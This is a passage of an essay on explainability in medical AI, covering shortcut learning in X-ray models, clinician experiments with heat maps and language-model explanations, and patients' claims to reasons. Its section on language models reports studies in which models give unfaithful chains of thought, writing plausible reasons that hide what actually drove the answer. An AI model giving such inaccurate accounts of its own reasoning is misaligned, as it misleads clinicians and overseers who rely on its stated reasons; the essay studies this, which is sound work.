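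London is right about where the error lay, and Caruana and colleagues also describe the pattern as true. But London's rule only helps people who notice that they are asking a different question. The project's researchers knew their data well, and the neural networks were still a strong candidate for a clinical trial until the asthma rule turned up. London's rule also doesn't identify which patients are in danger. London adds that a model with fuller data on treatment would have learned how dangerous asthma is without intensive care, but that would be true only if enough asthmatic patients had gone without it.

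Ordinary accuracy testing would not have caught the error. Suppose that 4% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die if sent home. The model gives them a 4% risk. This looks accurate when researchers test the model on new patients, because those patients also had intensive care and 4% of them died. It would look just as accurate at another hospital that treats asthma the same way. A developer who corrected the asthma term would probably see the model's measured accuracy fall.

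A randomised trial of the model's advice would measure the right thing, but it could still miss the problem. If each arm had 1,000 patients, including 50 with asthma, about 100 patients per arm might die under usual care. Sending the asthmatic patients home would raise deaths among them from two to ten. Those eight extra deaths could easily be put down to chance, or better advice for everyone else might cancel them out, as in the invented hospital with transferred patients.

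Testers could have found the fault in an opaque model by changing "asthma" from no to yes in old records, if they had thought of asthma. They could also have varied all 46 features in turn, but that would in effect produce a post hoc explanation, so testing a model overlaps with explaining it.

People can misread the graphs. They recognised the asthma pattern as a threat because they already knew that asthma is serious, but with a less familiar condition they might dismiss a true pattern or accept a misleading one. Caruana and colleagues warn against treating the patterns as causal. The risk of death jumps at about age 67, for example, which might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, or might mean nothing. Correcting the model also involves guesswork. Someone who redraws the asthma graph so that asthma raises the risk has to decide by how much, and if hardly any asthmatic patients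 went without intensive care, the data can't show the right amount. Deleting asthma and retraining the model might not help either, because a related feature such as wheezing could take its place.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The asthma pattern arose from good medical care and would probably appear in many hospitals. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in a model's training data for reasons unrelated to the disease, but fails elsewhere.

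In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a patient with the disease higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

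A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1% of those from NIH, so a network could do well by identifying where an image came from. A formula that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai.

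To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, but the rates at the two hospitals differed:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

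The network trained on equal rates scored worst at the original hospitals and best in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain any other way.

Testing at another hospital exposed this fault, and inspection helped to explain it. Heat maps of the network that identified hospitals highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. However, nearly three-quarters of the regions in a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the source, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

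A hospital that builds a model only for its own patients may not think to test it elsewhere, but such a model can rely on shortcuts too. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified every time whether a portable X-ray came from a ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%), so a model could use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers realised only after looking through the images by hand.

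Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained models on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), using 408 positive images, mostly from scientific articles and websites, and more than 112,000 negative images from the NIH. The model lost half of its predictive performance when tested on images from Spain.

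The first sign of a problem again came from outside testing. Heat maps then suggested that the model was using features such as left-right markers, arrows added to the images, and the edges of the picture. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by editing images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predictions shifted more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

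DeGrave and colleagues also found a shortcut that outside testing had missed. Infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in both collections, so a model that relied on shoulder position could keep part of its score in Spain without recognising the disease. Differences in patients' sex or the angle of the X-ray could also help the model in both collections. They conclude that only a minority of the model's performance came from real signs of COVID-19, and that explanation methods should be required before such models are used in clinics.

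The study is good evidence that inspection can add something to outside testing, though the heat maps only pointed to possible problems. The editing experiments confirmed them, and those experiments need only the model's inputs and outputs.

Researchers can sometimes find a shortcut without examining the diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes simple detectors that look for differences between the positive and negative images in a dataset. One popular COVID-19 collection had telltale differences in sharpness and contrast, while three collections that medical professionals put together did not.

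### Are newer models any better?

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested four recent models that screen chest X-rays for many conditions. The researchers used an image generator to add one abnormality to a normal scan while leaving the rest of the anatomy largely unchanged. Adding fluid in the lungs should raise the score for that condition and perhaps for related heart problems. In all four models, adding any one condition changed the scores for all the others, including unrelated ones such as hernia. When the researchers added a lung mass, the scores for every other condition rose by 20 to 58 percentile points even in the less affected of the two largest models.

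The models seem to have learned that a patient with one abnormality probably has others. This is often true of patients at any hospital, so testing the models at another one might not reveal the problem. Cooke and colleagues found it by altering the input and watching the output, a method that works on a black box.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the generator made unrequested changes. For most conditions, it also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of images, so some of the shifts in score may have been correct. Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on both real and edited scans. It performed better on outside data for five of six conditions, but it tended to overlook a second abnormality when one was already present.

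In another long-standing shortcut, a model meant to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays can learn to look for the chest drain, an easily visible tube that doctors use to treat the condition. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that one network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Patients without drains are the ones who most need the diagnosis. The researchers found this fault by comparing test results for the two groups, without looking inside the network or going to another hospital.

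In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the same shortcut inside a newer model trained on both images and medical reports. They attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, to successive stages of the network and measured how confident each one was. The idea came from *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which compared a network trained on ordinary X-rays with one trained on X-rays containing planted shortcuts. The shortcuts left distinctive patterns of confidence in the inner layers.

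Pedersen and colleagues found that confidence rose late in the network, as it had with planted shortcuts confined to one part of the image. This is weak evidence that the model relies on drains, because confidence also rose for patients with collapsed lungs and no drain. The final AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the older network. The labels were also unreliable, as three of the five images they checked by eye contained a drain that the labels had missed. In this case, looking inside the network was less informative than comparing results for patients with and without drains, and both methods depended on knowing which patients had drains.

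Some shortcuts may be invisible on any heat map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can use subtle cues that people can't see. If such a cue is spread across the lungs, a heat map will highlight the lungs and look reassuring.

### Developers, auditors and clinicians

Evidence that explanations help developers is not evidence that they help clinicians. The people who found these faults had thousands of cases, time to run experiments, and the option of retraining or abandoning the model. A clinician at the bedside has one patient and perhaps a few minutes, and can only follow the output or set it aside.

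Grote thinks heat maps help developers spot glaring shortcuts, such as a model's reliance on text in the corner of an image. But each map covers a single case, and it shows where the model is sensitive, not what it has detected there. Some maps may not describe the model at all. Grote cites an experiment by Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who compared heat maps from a trained network with those from an untrained one with random weights. For several popular methods, the maps often looked much the same. An auditor can run this check before relying on a method, but a clinician has no practical way to do so.

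Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, accept that explanations can't replace trials but think they can make trials more worthwhile. Trials are slow and expensive, and many fail. According to Cinà and colleagues, developers discard the vast majority of models before testing because explanation methods show them to be clinically implausible. They give no figures, so it is hard to know how common this is or how many good models developers discard. The pneumonia project is one clear case, since the researchers kept the neural networks out of a trial that might have harmed patients.

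Cinà and colleagues also think explanations can help at the bedside, depending on the data. A single pixel has no medical meaning, so a doctor who sees a highlighted kidney can't tell whether the model has recognised a kidney. Each entry in a health record does have a meaning, so if a tool lists blood sugar and body mass index as its main reasons, a doctor can consider whether those make sense for the patient and report a strange answer to the developers. A doctor might have caught the asthma problem this way if the tool had listed asthma as a reason for sending someone home.

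Someone who holds the Validation View can accept most of this. Inspection by developers and auditors can be part of adequate validation, alongside trials and tests at other hospitals. For example, knowing the inputs to Epic's sepsis model helped explain its poor performance. The Explanation View is stricter because it requires the clinician to have an explanation of each output. The X-ray studies give that requirement little support.

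### Do interpretable models have to be less accurate?

If an interpretable model were as accurate as an opaque one, developers could avoid many of these problems by choosing it. London describes the pneumonia researchers as preferring less accurate but more transparent models. That was true in the 1990s, but in 2015 the interpretable model was the most accurate of the five that Caruana and colleagues compared. They also tried the methods on a much larger set of records, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

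| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison leaves out neural networks. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this work, reports that the new model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. But simple models don't always match neural networks. On another of the original pneumonia datasets, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

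These results fit Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. Hatherley and colleagues explain that her claim is most plausible for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure. Rudin adds that people who understand a model can find problems in their data and build a better model next time. She would allow a black box in high-stakes decisions only if nobody could build an equally accurate interpretable model.

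More recently, Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard methods on twenty structured datasets and also found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But a model can be interpretable in principle and still be too large to read in full. The hospital readmission model had 4,456 terms. A doctor could see which terms mattered most for one patient, but nobody is likely to check every graph for another error like the one about asthma.

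Images are harder for interpretable models. Grote doubts that regressions or decision trees can match deep learning on them, and has more hope for hybrids that build an interpretable part into a deep network. One hybrid, by Alina Barnett and colleagues (2021), judges a breast lump on a mammogram by comparing its edges with examples that radiologists have marked. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91, though Grote notes that it's unclear how an unrestricted network would have done on the same task. Free text is probably harder still, since nobody has built an interpretable model that can do what GPT-4o does in the Kenyan clinics.

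Accuracy comparisons also depend on where researchers test the models. In the X-ray experiment, the network that couldn't exploit differences between hospitals scored 0.739 at the original sites, while the one that exploited them most scored 0.899. A developer who saw only those scores would have chosen the second network, which did worse in Indiana. An interpretable model that ignores shortcuts may look inferior for the same reason. But simplicity alone doesn't keep a model accurate at new sites. DeGrave and colleagues also tried simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a standard network, and these lost just as much performance on outside data.

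Grote would accept a somewhat lower score for a model whose behaviour is well understood and stable across hospitals. This is reasonable if the interpretable model is more stable, which developers have to show by testing it. If an opaque model detects more cancers at every hospital that tries it, London has a strong case for accusing those who reject it of lethal prejudice.

Hatherley and colleagues again reply that accuracy doesn't help patients if clinicians ignore the tool. They cite research in which people were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice when they found the algorithm opaque. They argue that even if this reluctance is only a prejudice, a less accurate tool that clinicians will use may do more good. They also describe interviews in which some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge themselves. For that purpose, a pathologist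 may care more about seeing why the tool chose an area than about a small gain in accuracy.

This reply depends on how clinicians respond to a particular tool, and opacity doesn't always deter them. In the Taiwanese trial, the ECG alerts included no explanations, yet patients with high-risk tracings still received more intensive care.

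## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

A clinician can misuse a tool's advice by rejecting it when it is right or following it when it is wrong. An explanation at the bedside is supposed to make both mistakes less common, and in principle it could help a lot. Suppose a doctor choosing between two treatments is right 80% of the time, a tool is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients, and the tool will be right on 18 of those. A doctor who always defers to the tool will choose correctly for 90 patients, while one who could tell from the explanation which of them was right whenever they disagreed would choose correctly for 98.

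Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, describe how an explanation might help a doctor decide. A doctor plans to give treatment X, but a tool recommends treatment Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this, learns that people of that ethnicity are more prone to a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind. In another case, she might find that the tool had wrongly linked a condition to ethnicity, and keep to her plan. If the tool were a black box, she would have to either override advice that is usually right or abandon her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it.

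Lim and colleagues call this weighing of a tool's reasons "critical engagement", and think it would also help doctors learn and keep their skills. Savulescu's earlier paper with Prince rejects the Explanation View, but the two positions are compatible because Lim and colleagues claim only that transparency is valuable, not that clinicians must have it. They count post hoc explanations as transparent only if they closely match how the model reached its output.

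### How to make a heat map or a list of factors

Developers can make a simple heat map with much the same arithmetic that trains a network. A program works out how the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter:

importance of a pixel = size of the change in the score ÷ size of the change in the pixel

The program does this for every pixel and colours the most important ones red. Grad-CAM, a popular variation, uses one of the network's later layers, which produces coarse grids showing where various patterns occur in the image. The program weights each grid by its influence on the score, adds the grids together and stretches the result over the image.

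Neither kind of map shows what the model detected in the red areas. In Rudin's example of a dog photograph, the map for the answer "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "flute".

Developers often use one of two methods, LIME or SHAP, to produce a list of weighted factors. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the patient's score and the average score and divides it among the patient's characteristics.

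Suppose the model's average risk score is 10%. It gives a patient 18% if it has only her age, 14% if it has only the fact that she wheezes, and 30% if it has both. Age adds 8 points if it is added first and 16 if it is added second, so SHAP assigns age the average, 12 points. Wheezing adds 4 or 12 points, so it gets 8. These contributions add up to the full rise of 20 points, but they don't show that the two factors together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. A doctor who subtracted the 8 points for wheezing would expect 22% from age alone, but the model gives 18%.

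### Can an approximate explanation be useful?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that people fill the gaps in explanations of an AI tool's individual outputs with their own assumptions. For example, a heat map might highlight part of a lung on the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia. The tool's pneumonia score may have depended on a cloudy patch in the lung, the nearby edge of the heart, or a texture that came from the scanner. A radiologist will tend to assume it was the cloudy patch, because that is what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that such explanations are no substitute for thorough validation.

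Boris Babic and colleagues (2021) object that a post hoc explanation is a rationale produced by a second program, and may not give the real reasons for the first program's output. It may give doctors only a false impression that they understand the tool, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, nobody would need the original model.

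Even an accurate explanation can be hard to use. Lim and colleagues discuss an imaginary patient called Hal, for whom a tool recommends palliative care over chemotherapy, and the explanation is that Hal likes to play badminton. Hal's doctor has no way to tell whether this stands in for something relevant, such as fitness, or is an accident of the training data.

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) that an explanation can be useful without being exact. They argue that scientists learn a lot from simplified models that are literally false, and that doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons don't match what went on in their brains. They cite research in which post hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a change in a model's input would change its output. In an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues,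 which they also cite, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the tool's predictions alone. According to Hatherley and colleagues, the experts with explanations were more likely to follow accurate predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

This is a good answer to the claim that only an exact explanation can help. Developers can also test how close an approximation is, for example by checking whether LIME's weighted sum predicts the model's output for new altered copies of the record. But doctors can misread even a close approximation, and a poor one can mislead them, so experiments are needed to find out whether explanations improve decisions.

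### Biased advice with and without heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

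Each clinician then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. Accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

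The heat maps may have helped a little, but they did not stop biased advice from misleading some clinicians. Clinicians who saw biased advice did about two points better with a heat map, though the data are compatible with anything from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. In one case, the biased model predicted pneumonia because of signs of old age, such as low bone density. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat map highlighted areas outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

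Those clinicians may have shown automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Clinicians can also follow wrong advice because they weighed the evidence carefully and found it persuasive, but it is hard to see how anyone who had thought about the heat map could have found it a good reason to diagnose pneumonia.

Lim and colleagues respond that these clinicians didn't really understand what the explanations implied, and that Jabbour's team recommended better design and clearer information rather than abandoning explanations. They also cite experiments outside medicine in which some kinds of explanation reduced over-reliance. This is a fair defence of explanations in general, but the bone-density map should have been easy to question, since it highlighted a part of the image that had nothing to do with pneumonia. If clinicians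 need training to use a clue like that, adding a heat map does not by itself make a tool safer.

### Trust and accuracy

Later experiments have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants. In the 13 studies that tested whether explanations affected performance, explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count doesn't account for the size of each study or effect, but it gives little reason to expect a reliable benefit. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics.

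Ten studies in the review measured attitudes such as trust, which rose in four, fell in three and didn't change in three. Higher trust isn't necessarily good. In two of the studies where trust fell, the drop was reasonable because the explanations accompanied wrong advice. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations that contained no information produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

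Explanations can increase clinicians' trust in an AI tool without clearly improving their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) compared ordinary AI support with a system designed to give the kind of reasons a dermatologist would. Clinicians trusted the system that gave reasons significantly more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses when using it. Their accuracy also rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

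*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a later experiment that did find a benefit. The 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations, with melanomas and harmless moles weighted equally. The average gain is probably real, but 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations, 22 did the same and 34 did better.

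In one experiment, explanations added little to the accuracy of neurosurgeons who already had an AI's predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with heat maps added as explanations. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heat maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The heat maps always came last, so even that small gain might have come from looking at the scans again. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

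How much an explanation helps may depend on its type and on the clinician's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises two experiments. In one, by Drew Prinster and colleagues, radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the case at hand than with those based on typical examples. In the other, by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly.

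### Why average accuracy can mislead

An explanation can improve average accuracy without helping anyone to recognise bad advice. For a decision with a right and a wrong answer:

accuracy = share of advice that is right × how often people follow it + share that is wrong × how often people correct it

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations increased the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At these rates, explanations would raise participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 67.2% if 80% of a tool's advice were right, but would lower it slightly, from 47.5% to 46.9%, if only 25% were right. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants tell good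 advice from bad.

A small rise in accuracy could therefore mean that clinicians became better at judging the advice, or just that they followed it more often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* can't show which happened, because all the advice in the experiment was correct. Senoner's result is more impressive because the radiologists also overruled more of the wrong predictions. But in three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

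Greater compliance can still benefit patients if a tool is much more accurate than its users. But in that case validation justifies following the advice, and the explanation only persuades people to do so. The Explanation View needs evidence that explanations improve clinicians' judgement of individual outputs, and most of these experiments haven't found any.

Explanations may make clinicians more cautious even when they don't change the diagnosis, though the evidence is weak. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports on software that suggests genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When predictions came with explanations, participants lost more confidence after wrong predictions and gained more after correct ones. The differences were small and uncertain, but a clinician who loses confidence in a wrong diagnosis may order another test.

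### Do language models give their real reasons?

A heat map looks technical, and most people know that reading one takes some skill. Language models, by contrast, write reasons in ordinary prose, often without being asked. Many are trained to produce a chain of thought, a series of written steps before the final answer. The model uses these steps as it generates its answer, which often makes the answer more accurate. The steps may still not be faithful, meaning that they may not reflect what actually determined the answer.

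Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reflects what influenced its answer by changing the prompt and comparing the answers and explanations. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with general reasoning questions. They gave models several worked examples in which the correct option was always labelled (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

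*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Afolabi and colleagues removed one step at a time from language-model reasoning about medical questions and checked whether the answer changed. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed alone, and removing a step improved answers about as often as it made them worse. This probably understates how much the reasoning matters, because two steps may contain the same information, in which case deleting just one has no effect. Still, a doctor who reads ten steps and finds one of them convincing has little reason to think that the answer depended on it.

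A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers to clinical questions were often less faithful to the stated reasoning than incorrect ones. The paper compares this to a medical student who has memorised that old people with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will often be right, but will miss the patient whose ECG shows a different cause. If a language model reaches an answer by a similar association and then writes a careful argument for it, a doctor who checks the argument is not checking what produced the answer.

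### How physicians respond to fluent reasons

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested explanations on 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some saw only a tool's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images, or a language model's written explanation supporting the prediction, whether it was right or wrong. The prediction alone raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, while the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the written explanations improved diagnosis. They did make physicians' confidence better match their accuracy.

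Wrong predictions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, with or without written reasons. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, and medical students who did the same task were more inclined to follow the tool. Members of the public, who had an easier task, were misled most by wrong predictions that came with written reasons. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu concludes that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Expertise may well protect physicians, but this experiment is weak evidence for it because, without AI, they put the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not fall much.

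Physicians who started with more correct answers were easier to mislead. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer written questions alone, then showed them a language model's answers with links to sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones.

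What they did depended heavily on whether a source seemed to support the model's answer:

| | At least one source seemed to support it | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician held firm | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The physicians checked the sources, which usually helped but caused problems when a source appeared to support a wrong answer. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and those questions may have been harder. Every physician saw sources, so the experiment can't show how many would have kept their answers without them. It does suggest that evidence can be most harmful when it looks relevant but supports a wrong answer. Citations are easier to check than a model's reasoning, because a physician can open the source and read it.

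### The case against showing the reasoning

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that clinicians should not treat a chain of thought as an explanation. The steps may not reflect how the model produced its answer, and users often see only a summary written by a smaller model. Yet the text reads like a person thinking, which makes the system seem capable of good judgement. Clinicians who already believe that AI is cleverer than they are may then accept its judgement in place of their own. The paper mentions a study in paediatric care in which many participants failed to notice that explanations contradicted each other. When an explanation conflicted with known medical facts, some concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

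They don't think perfectly faithful reasoning would solve the problem, because a faithful account of a wrong answer can still be convincing. They cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which specific explanations seemed to make clinicians more likely to follow wrong recommendations. Doctors also have to draw on more than one source when making a judgement, including the patient's values. They accept that a chain of thought can make models more accurate, but want people to stop asking models for reasons to show to users. Like London, they would rely on clinical studies to justify using a tool.

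The argument is strongest against treating fluent prose as evidence that an answer is sound. Lim and colleagues make a similar point by imagining a doctor who hires a brilliant rhetorician to defend all her decisions, good and bad. Nobody should trust her more because the speeches are persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) provides some evidence for this. When participants saw only an AI's predictions, 30% of them were more accurate than the AI. The share was about the same with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade.

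But Lack and colleagues don't report an experiment on clinicians who read a chain of thought, and they acknowledge that reading one doesn't necessarily increase deference. Sometimes the main danger may be that clinicians ignore good advice. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians often didn't follow AI Consult's advice even when reviewers judged it appropriate.

Hiding all reasons would also remove claims that a clinician can check. Suppose a language model warns that a child's dose is too high because the child weighs 12 kilograms, but the clinician has just weighed the child at 21. The clinician can see that the warning is mistaken, however the model arrived at it. If the model had said only that the overall picture suggests an overdose, the clinician would have had no stated fact to check. Designers could therefore reasonably show checkable reasons and leave out vague ones.

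### Other ways to help clinicians judge advice

Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, want tools to give clinicians information that helps them judge how far to rely on an output, such as relevant reference cases. This fits the Validation View because it applies what testers have learned about a tool to the current patient. However, such information doesn't always help. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which showing clinicians how certain the AI was improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI indicated high certainty.

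Clinicians could also decide before they see the tool's advice. When Xu and colleagues showed physicians the tool's output first, a larger share of them were right only when the tool was right. Among physicians who saw written reasons, that share rose by 19 percentage points. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy, so the main reason to decide first is that it may keep clinicians thinking independently.

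*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes keeping the doctor's and the tool's judgements separate. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second doctor decides without seeing any explanation. In a reanalysis of an experiment with dermatologists, explained advice did no better than plain advice, while this method raised accuracy by three percentage points. A hospital would have to pay for the second doctor's time, but only when the first doctor and the tool disagreed.

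## Are patients owed reasons as well as results?

Patients might be entitled to explanations even if explanations never made clinicians more accurate. A patient has to agree to a treatment and live with its effects, and may want to know why the doctor recommends it. Holm bases the main argument for the Explanation View on this point and derives it from evidence-based medicine, which London's supporters usually cite in support of their own view.

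Evidence-based medicine is also meant to respect the patient's values, usually through shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose care together. Holm argues that they can't deliberate properly if the clinician can say only that a validated tool ranked one treatment first, which would mean that validation isn't enough for these decisions.

One part of Holm's argument proves less than it needs to. Holm imagines a patient, Hannah, who might refuse a treatment because of her religion or because it would stop her doing something she loves. A statistical output cannot settle what Hannah should do, but neither could a fully explained output or a randomised trial. Hannah's values give her doctor a reason to talk to her before acting. They are a reason to explain the output only if she needs the explanation to apply them.

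### What does the patient lack?

To show that patients do need explanations, Holm borrows a case from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. An opaque tool ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can describe the side effects but can't say why the tool expects surgery to work better than the alternatives. In Bjerring and Busch's version, the alternatives are chemotherapy and hormone treatment. The woman, Mary, knows how likely each treatment is to succeed, and she might strongly prefer one that the tool ranks low.

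So Mary has the options and the odds. Suppose the tool gives surgery a 90% chance of success and hormones 60%. If both figures are reliable, she can already ask whether keeping her breasts is worth a chance of success 30 percentage points lower.

Knowing the tool's reasons could still help Mary. She might learn that the 60% is wrong for her, for example because the tool treated a missing genetic test as a positive one. She might also find something she could change. Many women stop taking hormone tablets early because of side effects, and the tool might have given Mary a low figure because similar women in its training data tended to stop. If she knew that, she could decide to keep taking the tablets, with help for the side effects, and her chance might be well above 60%.

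Mary also needs to know things unrelated to the tool's inner workings, such as how it defines success. Halsted's radical mastectomy prevented local recurrences, but women who had it did not clearly live longer than women who had smaller operations. If the tool also defines success as avoiding local recurrence, surgery's 30-point lead may not mean that Mary would live longer by choosing it.

Mary should also ask where the figures come from. If doctors gave hormones mainly to women who were too frail for surgery, the tool might predict accurately how past patients fared and still be wrong about how Mary would do on hormones. A randomised comparison would help her more with this than a list of the factors behind her score. Her case is therefore partly an argument for better evidence. In *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, Gerdes calls for rigorous validation combined with post hoc explanations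 suited to the context, and argues that together they can support the autonomy of patients and physicians.

### Dignity, consent and persistence

Chan, who rejects lithium as a precedent for black boxes, also argues more generally that doctors must be able to explain what they recommend. Patients who get bad news may refuse to believe it, and an explanation can remove doubts that would delay treatment. Understanding how the doctor reached the diagnosis also preserves some of their dignity. Patients who don't know the rationale for a treatment can't properly weigh it against the alternatives, and may give up on it when side effects start.

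The research Chan cites supports a weaker conclusion. One study found that patients were more likely to stick to treatment if their doctors answered all their questions. But doctors who do so may differ from others in many ways, and patients may mostly ask about things that doctors can still explain when they use an opaque tool, such as side effects.

According to an article on communication that Chan also quotes, patients have more faith in a doctor who admits to not knowing an answer and promises to look into it than in one who dismisses the question. This suggests that a doctor can respect a patient by admitting that nobody knows why the tool gave its result. The promise to look into it is harder to keep, because there may be no way to find out why a black box gave a particular result.

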